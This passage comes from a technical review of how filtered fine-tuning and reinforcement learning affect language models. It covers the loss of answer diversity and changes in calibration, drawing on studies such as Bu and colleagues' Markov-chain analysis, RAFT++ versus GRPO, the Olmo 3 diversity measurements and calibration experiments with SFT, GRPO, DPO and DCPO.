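Rare methods can become rarer even when they appear in the samples and the verifier accepts every correct solution that uses them. As shown earlier, keeping every correct answer preserves the proportions among correct answers to any one prompt. The proportions can still change across prompts, because a common method often solves more prompts than a rare one. Suppose a model uses its usual method in 50% of attempts and an unusual one in 5%. The usual method works on 80% of questions, and the unusual one works only on the remaining 20%. In 1,000 attempts spread evenly over the questions, the usual method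 produces 400 correct solutions and the unusual one produces 10. The usual method was 10 times as common as the unusual one before filtering and is 40 times as common in the kept data.

Bu and colleagues analyse this process with a Markov chain, in which each reasoning step is a move from one state to another with a fixed probability. An *easy* path contains only moves that the model makes often, while a *hard* path includes at least one that it makes rarely. Either kind may be valid for a task, meaning that it solves some of the task's questions. The analysis assumes that a path's chance of solving a random question is proportional to how often the model takes it. This assumption makes easy paths succeed more often, although some questions can be solved only by hard paths.

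According to the main theorem, on-policy filtered fine-tuning and three RL algorithms without a KL penalty (REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO) all push the probability of every hard path arbitrarily close to zero with enough training. At each step where the paths divide, the easy continuation leads to reward more often, so training raises its probability more. The probabilities of all continuations must add up to one, so the hard continuation becomes less likely. The updated model then takes the easy path even more often.

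It makes sense that filtered fine-tuning and RL behave alike here. With rewards of 0 or 1 and fresh samples, both filtered fine-tuning and basic REINFORCE raise the probability of correct answers and give the others no weight. The theorem assumes training uses exact averages over all possible answers, so the drift isn't caused by rare paths failing to appear in a sample. In practice, sampling would also miss some rare paths, which would add to their loss.

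Bu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with four layers of two states each. The table shows where the model's attempts at the trained task ended up, and the last column gives the share of valid paths that were hard.

| Training | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Invalid | Hard share of valid paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 27% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2% |
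| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 6% |
| RL that rejects easy paths | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 26% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 26% |

Bu and colleagues propose discarding any sampled path whose probability under the current model has already reached a set limit. Easy paths then stop gaining probability once they reach the limit, and later updates go to the hard ones. They prove that this guarantees every valid hard path a minimum final probability. In the simulation, both this remedy and a KL penalty kept the hard share of valid paths close to its starting value. However, about a third of the attempts were still invalid under each, compared with 2–3% under the methods that favoured easy paths. Bu and colleagues describe the setting as a toy model and don't claim that the results apply directly to large language models.

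Developers already use a rough version of this remedy when they drop prompts that the model always solves, as in *SlimSearcher* and Olmo 3. But this filter removes whole prompts rather than particular solution paths. If a model solves a question six times in eight with its usual method, the question may stay in the training set, and all six solutions would then reinforce that method.

Keeping one correct answer per question would also help in the earlier two-method example. With 16 attempts at each question, the unusual method would find a correct answer to 56% of the questions that only it can solve. It would supply about 12% of the kept answers, compared with 2.4% when the filter keeps every correct answer.

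Developers can also generate more varied answers before filtering them. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a joke about cars five times, it gave the same joke about a fork in the road every time. When they asked for several jokes at once, with a probability for each, it produced five different ones. This kind of prompt raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across poems, stories and jokes, so training had made unusual answers harder to elicit without removing them. A filter that favours familiar text could still discard most of the added answers.

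## Does filtered fine-tuning lose more diversity than reinforcement learning?

In the closest comparison so far, on maths problems, filtered fine-tuning reduced variety faster than RL did. But that experiment measured only how spread out the models' next-word probabilities were, and a later study found that the same RL method also severely reduces a model's variety. In the most detailed study of a complete training recipe, the biggest drop in variety came from SFT on answers written by two other models.

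An older result points the other way. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RL on human feedback left much less variety among a model's answers to one prompt than SFT did. However, the SFT models in that study were trained to imitate reference answers rather than answers selected by a filter.

### Filtered fine-tuning as a bound on the RL objective

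Let R(y) be 1 if the filter accepts answer y and 0 if it rejects it. RL without a KL penalty maximises J(π), the average of R over the answers that the model π writes, which is simply the model's pass rate. Filtered fine-tuning only has answers from an earlier model, p. Importance weights connect the two. If u(y) = π(y)/p(y), then weighting each old answer by u gives the average under the new model:

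J(π) = E_p[u(y) R(y)]

For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting the smaller quantity in place of u gives

J(π) ≥ E_p[R(y)(1 + ln u(y))] = v E_q[ln π(y)] + C

Here v is the old model's pass rate, q is the distribution of kept answers, and C contains the terms that don't depend on π. SFT on the kept answers maximises E_q[ln π(y)], so it raises a lower bound on the pass rate, which RL maximises directly. Zhu, Su and colleagues present this result for rewards of 0 or 1 in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) credits Qin and Springenberg with the idea.

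The lower bound equals the true pass rate only while the new model gives each kept answer the same probability as the old one did. Suppose the old model passes 40% of the time and SFT fits the kept answers perfectly. Every kept answer becomes 2.5 times as likely and the true pass rate rises to 100%, but the bound gives 0.4 × (1 + ln 2.5), or 77%. If the old model passed 5% of the time, the bound would give 20%. The bound is therefore loosest on hard problems, where fine-tuning has to change the model most.

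Filtered fine-tuning can preserve diversity better than RL, even though its objective is looser. Suppose two correct answers make up 90% and 10% of a fixed set of kept data. RL without a KL penalty maximizes the pass rate, which is 100% for any mixture of the two, including one that drops the rarer answer. The SFT objective fits the data by forward KL, so it is highest only when the model keeps both answers in the same 90-to-10 ratio.

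Tightening the bound can weaken this protection. Dynamic fine-tuning weights each training answer by the probability that the current model already gives it. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives a tighter bound than plain SFT, but they argue that likely answers get more weight and become even more likely, so training narrows to a shrinking part of the data. They add a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. With 10,000 medical training questions, dynamic fine-tuning lowered the average score of Llama 2 7B from 31.4% to 29.2%, while the version with the penalty raised it to 42.0%. They measured accuracy and drift from the starting model, but not how varied the model's answers were.

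The protection also lasts only one round. When a developer draws new candidates from the updated model, p becomes that model, u returns to 1 and the bound is tight again. Filtered fine-tuning then takes the same step as the most basic form of RL, as in Bu and colleagues' analysis of rare reasoning paths. Each round protects the proportions in its own sample, which may already be less diverse than the first round's.

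### What lowering the rejected answers does

Current RL methods differ from this basic form mainly in how they treat failures. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, samples several answers per prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and −1, a single right answer among four gets a weight of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Filtered fine-tuning trains on the right answer and ignores the other three. If all four are right, every weight is zero and GRPO makes no change, whereas filtered fine-tuning trains on all four.

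To see how this could affect diversity, suppose a model can give three answers, each with its own adjustable score, and takes one training step with a step size of 0.1.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| After raising the common correct answer | 52.3% | 4.95% | 42.8% |
| After lowering the wrong answer | 52.5% | 5.02% | 42.5% |

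Raising the probability of the common answer lowers the probability of every other answer, including the rare correct one. Lowering the probability of the wrong answer raises that of the rare one slightly. But the common answer gains most in both cases. It starts out 10 times as likely as the rare one, and becomes about 10.6 times as likely after the first kind of step and 10.5 times after the second. Penalising failures should therefore slow the loss of rare correct answers but not stop it. The effects are harder to predict in a real network, where answers share parameters.

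Training a model to make failed answers less likely is risky when the samples are old. Le Roux and colleagues show that the part of the objective that covers failures has no upper limit. Training can always improve it by pushing a failed answer's probability closer to zero, which eventually breaks the model. Fresh samples limit this problem because a failed answer stops appearing in them once the model no longer generates it. Their method, TOPR, achieves the same effect with old samples by reducing a failed answer's weight as the model becomes less likely to generate it. TOPR treats successes exactly as SFT does.

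### RAFT++ against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, came closest to isolating the effect of ignoring failures. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a collection of about 860,000 maths problems. In each iteration the model attempted each of 1,024 problems four times, and a verifier checked the final answers.

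RAFT is a form of filtered fine-tuning that repeatedly samples new attempts from the model and trains it on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds importance weights and clipping, both taken from RL. Importance weights correct for changes in the model since it generated the attempts, and clipping stops a single update from changing a token's probability too much. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

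| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100. GRPO eventually overtook it by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama.

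Xiong and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and about 0.69 when it splits it evenly between two. In both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and RAFT++ improved more slowly once its entropy had settled at a low level. They argue that a model trained only on its successes soon stops trying different approaches, and so finds fewer new solutions to learn from.

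Loosening the clipping limit can also slow this down, without training on failures. By default, clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability once it has grown by a factor of 1.2. A token at 80% can therefore reach 96% in one update, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the limit to 1.28 for the Llama model, entropy stayed more stable, and this version of RAFT++, which still learned from correct attempts alone, beat the ordinary one later in training.

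GRPO's good results also come partly from filtering. Xiong and colleagues changed one feature at a time in REINFORCE, which does worse than GRPO. Removing the prompts on which every attempt failed gave the largest improvement, while dividing rewards by their standard deviation added little. GRPO skips those prompts automatically because it gives every attempt on them a weight of zero. A version of REINFORCE that drops the prompts a model always or never solves scored 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO.

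This is fair evidence that filtered fine-tuning reduces token entropy faster than reinforcement learning on problems with a verifier, but Xiong and colleagues didn't count how many different solutions each model could write. The result also may not carry over to open-ended prompts, where a reward model selects from several acceptable answers and may give higher scores to familiar text.

### How far RL narrows a model

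GRPO can also lose a lot of diversity. In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems. Average token entropy fell from 0.605 to 0.157 after 100 steps and to 0.041 after 580. With the 7-billion-parameter version, they sampled 16 attempts per problem and compared the first 300 characters of each. Nearly all the openings were different at the start of training, but by the end the ratio of unique openings to attempts was 0.66.

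Park and colleagues trace the narrowing to two features of the GRPO update. Common answers appear more often in each group of samples, so they receive more of the total update. GRPO also scales each token's update by how much its probability has risen since sampling, which favours tokens that are already becoming more likely. Their modified version, ReCo, gives less weight to answers the model was already likely to write and to tokens it is almost certain about. With ReCo, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's entropy still fell by nearly three quarters, to 0.164, and the larger model's ratio of unique openings stayed at 0.95.

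Narrowing matters in practice when a user or developer can run many attempts. Pass@64 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 tries. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before RL | After GRPO | After ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 46.2% | 57.5% |

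GRPO barely improved the larger Qwen model's score on this measure, and it lowered the Llama model's score by 13.5 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GRPO raised the single-attempt success rate only from 61% to 62% and lowered pass@64 from 88% to 74%.

On one geometry problem, all eight of the GRPO model's attempts applied the same theorem. The ReCo model's eight attempts included one solution that used coordinates and two that started from a different but equivalent formula. All 16 attempts were correct, so a verifier would have scored both sets the same.

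These experiments show that RL with a verifier can remove most of a model's token entropy. None of them included filtered fine-tuning, so they don't show whether RAFT++ would have removed more.

### Diversity through the Olmo 3 recipe

Olmo 3 allows a broader test because the Allen Institute released versions from each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 of the 7-billion-parameter versions, from three lines that share a base model.

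The *Think* line learns to reason before answering. Its training starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and then a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The *Instruct* line, which answers directly, starts from the Think model after its SFT stage and adds a second round of SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then DPO and the same kind of RL. The six *RL-Zero* models are trained from the base model with RL alone, using rewards for maths, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

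Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries, maths and code to stories and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues used four measures of diversity:

- Lexical diversity counts distinct sequences of words, with an adjustment for length.
- Semantic diversity is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It is zero when all the answers mean the same.
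- Logical diversity comes from a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreements.
- The Vendi score turns the semantic distances into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16.

The next table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

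| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Instruct ended its SFT stage with 38% less diversity than the base model, but its diversity rose during that stage. The stage started from a model with 38% of the base model's diversity and ended at 62%, so further SFT on more varied data restored about two fifths of what the Think model had lost.

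This fits the evidence from Skobelev and colleagues that SFT moves a model's diversity towards that of its training data, whether the model starts out more or less diverse. They also prove that the probability of two answers to the same prompt being identical can differ between the model and its data source by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, which SFT minimises. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.1. For long answers, though, the divergence over whole texts can easily exceed 1, and any gap is then possible under the limit. In the Think line, the drop more likely comes from the narrowness of two related teachers than from SFT itself.

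The answers became more alike in meaning, while their wording stayed as varied or became more varied. For story prompts, lexical diversity in the Think line rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8 in both the Think and Instruct lines. The Think line's largest losses were on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (79%), and on PRISM's conversations about contested topics (78%).

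The effect of RL depended on the starting model and the reward. RL slightly increased the diversity of the Think model, which had little left by then. On grade-school maths, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's diversity during RL, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

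### Why the Olmo 3 figures don't isolate filtering

The table's figures of 93% for RL and 38% for SFT don't show which method loses more diversity, because the lines differ in too many ways. Most importantly, the answers in the SFT stage came from other models, so its result combines the effects of the new source, the filters and SFT itself. Isolating the filters' effect would require a second model trained on randomly chosen answers from the same teachers, the control Lambert recommends. In RAFT, by contrast, the model learns from its own answers, so a narrow teacher can't cause any loss of diversity.

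RL-Zero's 93% diversity figure also reflects how little those models improved. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56% of the grade-school maths problems, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61%, and the final Think model solved 93%. On story prompts, the RL-Zero models kept all the base model's diversity, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their rewards didn't cover stories or many of the other tasks. This helps reconcile the diversity figure with the collapse that Park and colleagues found, since they measured token entropy on the kind of problem that the reward targeted.

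The order of the stages matters too. In the two main lines, RL came last, after SFT had removed most of the variety. If RL had come first, it might have appeared to cause more of the loss.

### Lost variety and removed errors

Some reductions in diversity don't harm users. If a model gets half its answers wrong, its answers vary partly because the wrong ones differ from the right ones and from each other. If training removes the errors, measured diversity falls even though every valid answer remains.

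Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the two effects. They measured semantic diversity across all 16 answers to a prompt, and then across only the correct ones. For example, if diversity falls by 0.15 across all answers and by 0.10 across the correct ones, two thirds of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike and one third from removing errors.

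| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Maths (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These results are the best evidence that losing diversity isn't always harmful. On HumanEval, nearly all the variety that disappeared consisted of programs that didn't work. On grade-school maths, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7. The Think and Instruct models got about 15 right on this task, and across most of the six tasks their correct answers scored between 1.3 and 1.6. A user would therefore get many more correct answers, with only slightly less variety among them.

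The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing, because text embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. On a 0-to-1 measure of program structure, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions differed from each other by 0.53 on average. Correct solutions from the base and RL-Zero models differed by 0.89, but that figure comes from a different benchmark, MBPP.

When a model's correct answers are less diverse, a developer gains less from sampling it repeatedly. On grade-school maths, voting (taking the most common of 16 answers) improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between the RL-Zero maths model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off, which each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's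 correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy, because the most common answer was often a misconception.

The lost diversity can't be split this way for stories or contested questions, because no verifier can identify which of the missing answers were errors. The final Think and Instruct models clearly write better stories than the base model, but their stories are more alike. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, and their answers on PRISM more than 80% of the time.

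It is unclear whether viewpoints also disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show which perspectives a model has lost. On PRISM, although the embeddings of the Think model's answers had moved close together, the answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. The Instruct model's answers no longer did. The contradictions could reflect different stances or just incoherence.

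### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Measuring diversity also requires knowing roughly how similar answers should be. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models even wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Answers to unrelated questions had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

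Jiang and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so their study can't show whether filtering or RL caused the similarity. They list shared data and contamination with synthetic text among the possible explanations.

In work more directly relevant to filters, they also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and LLM judges. The scores tracked human ratings less well among answers of similar quality and where people disagreed. But part of the weaker match is statistical, because any predictor looks worse when the ratings it predicts hardly vary.

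Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often a format. They used responses from 43 of the original models to compare answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers express the same idea.

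The critique concedes that an effect remains. In the Hivemind study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But this ratio would be above 1 for any group whose members sometimes have the same idea, including a group of people. To show that models repeat themselves too much, researchers would need human answers to the same questions, and the Hivemind study has none. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

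The study's best-known example shows why the baseline matters. Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors about time from 25 models and described a group around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label responses from the 43 original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The responses were therefore heavily concentrated on one idea, not split into two groups. In newer responses from 15 other models, the river's share was 80.5%. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so a human sample might be concentrated too.

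The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is worded more carefully than the version Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the two groups as regions in a two-dimensional plot, and the figure for unrelated questions as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

The two teams also disagreed about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the Hivemind paper as concluding that lasting solutions must come from training, but the paper's current text describes training as one part of a broader approach. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewording the prompt, it helped somewhat. With the most effective wordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, not a significant change, and more responses could not be classified.

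That seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use can't restore diversity on their own. But they tested switching off the Think models' reasoning, not using different prompts. Switching off reasoning restored almost no diversity and cut accuracy by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers.

The missing human baseline matters less for the Olmo 3 results, because they compare each trained model with its own base model on the same prompts. They could still overstate the loss of diversity if training gives every answer the same layout and tone, since embeddings may then move closer together even though the ideas differ as much as before. Labelling the idea or stance in each answer would distinguish a loss of ideas from a change in style, but none of these studies did that for two models trained from the same starting point, one by filtered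 fine-tuning and the other by RL.

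## Which leaves a model better calibrated, filtered fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

In two 2026 studies that trained the same model both ways, supervised fine-tuning left it much better calibrated than reinforcement learning did. But most of the fine-tuning data came from benchmark labels, and one study also trained on wrong answers marked as wrong. Neither study tested a model trained only on answers that passed a correctness filter. Arithmetic suggests that such a model could end up about as well calibrated as either the fine-tuned model or the reinforcement-learned one, depending partly on how many answers the developer keeps per question.

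### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in each of five answers, and four of them are right. It is 60% confident in each of the other five, and two of them are right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

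*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares the model with two others that give the same answers with different confidence.

| Confidence in the two sets of answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
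|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% and 95% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The third model's confidence is far too high overall but ranks its answers as well as the first model's does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on how researchers group the answers.

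Confidence can mean the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, the confidence it states ("I'm 80% sure"), or its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one sense and badly in another, and users usually see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

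### What a correctness filter does to confidence

Suppose a model says it is "70% sure" of 1,000 answers and 700 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A correctness filter keeps the 700 right answers and discards the 300 errors that made "70%" accurate. If the model also said "I don't know" 200 times, the filter discards all of those too.

SFT on the kept answers teaches the model to imitate their wording, so it may go on saying "70% sure" about as often as before. More importantly, the kept answers can't correct a model that misjudges its own accuracy. If only 400 of the 1,000 answers had been right, the filter would have kept those 400, each with the words "70% sure", and removed the 600 wrong ones that showed the model was overconfident.

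Scoring confidence on the kept data would make calibration even worse by rewarding certainty. Over all 1,000 answers in the original example, a stated confidence of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.21 and 100% gets 0.30, where lower is better. Over the 700 kept answers, 70% gets 0.09 and 100% gets 0.

Token probabilities can change even if the wording doesn't. For example, suppose 100 multiple-choice questions look alike to the model, and the right answer is A for 70 and B for 30. The model gives A a probability of 70% each time, so it starts out calibrated. If the developer samples equally from every question and keeps all the correct answers, there will be 49 As (70 × 0.7) for every 9 Bs (30 × 0.3), so A will make up 84% of the data.

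If the developer instead samples answers to each question until one is correct, and keeps only that one, the data contain A and B in the true ratio of 70 to 30. Under RL with no KL penalty, the model does best by always choosing A, which earns the reward 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the original mixture.

| Training | Probability of A after training | How often A is right |
|---|---|---|
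| SFT on one correct answer per question | 70% | 70% |
| SFT on every correct answer | 84% | 70% |
| RL, trained to its optimum | 100% | 70% |

A second round of keeping every correct answer would raise the 84% to 93%, so repeated filtering brings the model closer to the RL result. The example assumes the model answers directly and fits its training data perfectly.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same tasks

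Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with SFT, GRPO and DPO on seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For the other three, school maths and two versions of a trivia test, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

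| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Their theory resembles the example above. SFT matches the frequencies in the data, which gives good calibration if the data represent the task. RL raises the probability of whatever earns more reward, even by a small margin, until the model is nearly certain of it. DPO trains only the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't tie the probability of either answer to how often that answer is right.

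Xie and colleagues sorted the trivia answers by confidence into ten equal groups. With GRPO, the model was 1% confident in a group that was right 44% of the time, and 96% confident in the next group up, which was right 67% of the time. With SFT, confidence in the corresponding groups was 46% and 64%, almost the same as their accuracy. GRPO had rewarded correct "Yes" or "No" verdicts, so the best strategy was to give the more likely verdict every time.

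This matters when a system uses confidence to decide whether to look something up. Raising the lookup threshold from 10% to 90% confidence increased the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because few of its answers had confidence between those two levels. The SFT model's rate rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the system looks things up.

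Average calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.163 to 0.135 after GRPO and AUROC hardly changed, despite the paper's general claim that GRPO makes confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. The starting model had already been through RL, so the experiment is better evidence that SFT can correct overconfidence than of how much RL harms calibration.

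Filtering played only a small part in the SFT result. The classification data used the benchmarks' own labels. For maths and trivia, the researchers kept the model's first correct answer to each question, which is filtered fine-tuning. But they trained the "Yes" and "No" judgments on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, so the SFT model learned about confidence from errors that a correctness filter would have removed.

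Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while fine-tuning on the maths benchmark's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. The DPO comparison is weaker because the rejected answer for every maths and trivia question was blank. Those pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer to no answer, but didn't teach it to prefer a right answer to a wrong one.

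### Why reasoning makes calibration harder

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on three sizes of Qwen3 and four datasets covering common sense and content moderation. Both methods reduced the starting model's expected calibration error in all 12 combinations, and SFT reduced it more each time. GRPO was about three points more accurate on average.

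But their SFT models gave only the final label, while their GRPO models reasoned first, and reasoning makes the label's probability almost useless as a measure of confidence. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the starting models, 95% to nearly 100% of the labels had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different label, the model switched to that label at least 92% of the time, still with near certainty. The label follows from the reasoning, so its probability carries little information about whether the reasoning is sound.

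They conclude that RL can't improve this kind of calibration, because the samples contain almost no moderately confident answers to reinforce. A filter can only choose from those same samples, so filtered fine-tuning on reasoning traces would probably produce overconfident final tokens too. When an answer is wrong, their remedy trains the model towards an even spread of the label's probability over the options, so it also needs the wrong answers that a correctness filter discards.

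Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. On one competition benchmark, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The next table shows averages over five benchmarks. Its last column includes only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Judging from the reported values, the column appears to average over those groups alone, which is why it can exceed the ECE.

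| Training | Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Gap in overconfident groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

GRPO worsened overconfidence in token probabilities but slightly reduced it in stated confidence. AUROC fell for both, from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, for stated confidence. The model was right more often after GRPO, but its confidence was less useful for identifying its remaining errors.

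Ma and colleagues prove that, for RL without a bonus for variety, putting all the probability on a single answer is one of many equally good solutions. They argue that RL must reach this solution, but their proof doesn't show that. The 70–30 example gives a more general argument for overconfidence, because a model that can't tell which answer is right gains by always choosing the likelier one.

Their method, DCPO, separates the two goals. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a number for its confidence. The reward for correctness changes only the reasoning and answer, and a second reward changes only the number. The target for the number combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right. If five of the eight were right and both parts had equal weight, the target would be 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong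 one. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

A developer could use the same idea in filtered fine-tuning by recording each question's pass rate before discarding the failed answers, then adding that rate to the kept answers as stated confidence. This may work less well than in RL, because DCPO's ECE rose to 0.223 when its training used answers from an older version of the model.

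In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced RLCR, which adds a calibration score to the usual reward for correctness. They found that ordinary RL harmed calibration and that RLCR improved both calibration and accuracy. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR also greatly improved calibration but was about a point less accurate than GRPO overall and seven points less accurate on one competition benchmark.

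The two kinds of training can also work together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models state only a few high confidence values, and continue to do so throughout RL. RL can hardly reinforce "40% sure" if the model almost never says it. Adding an SFT stage that taught a wider range of values reduced calibration error under all five RL algorithms they tried, with similar accuracy. Filtering the SFT data for correctness alone wouldn't have supplied the missing values.

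### When SFT makes calibration worse

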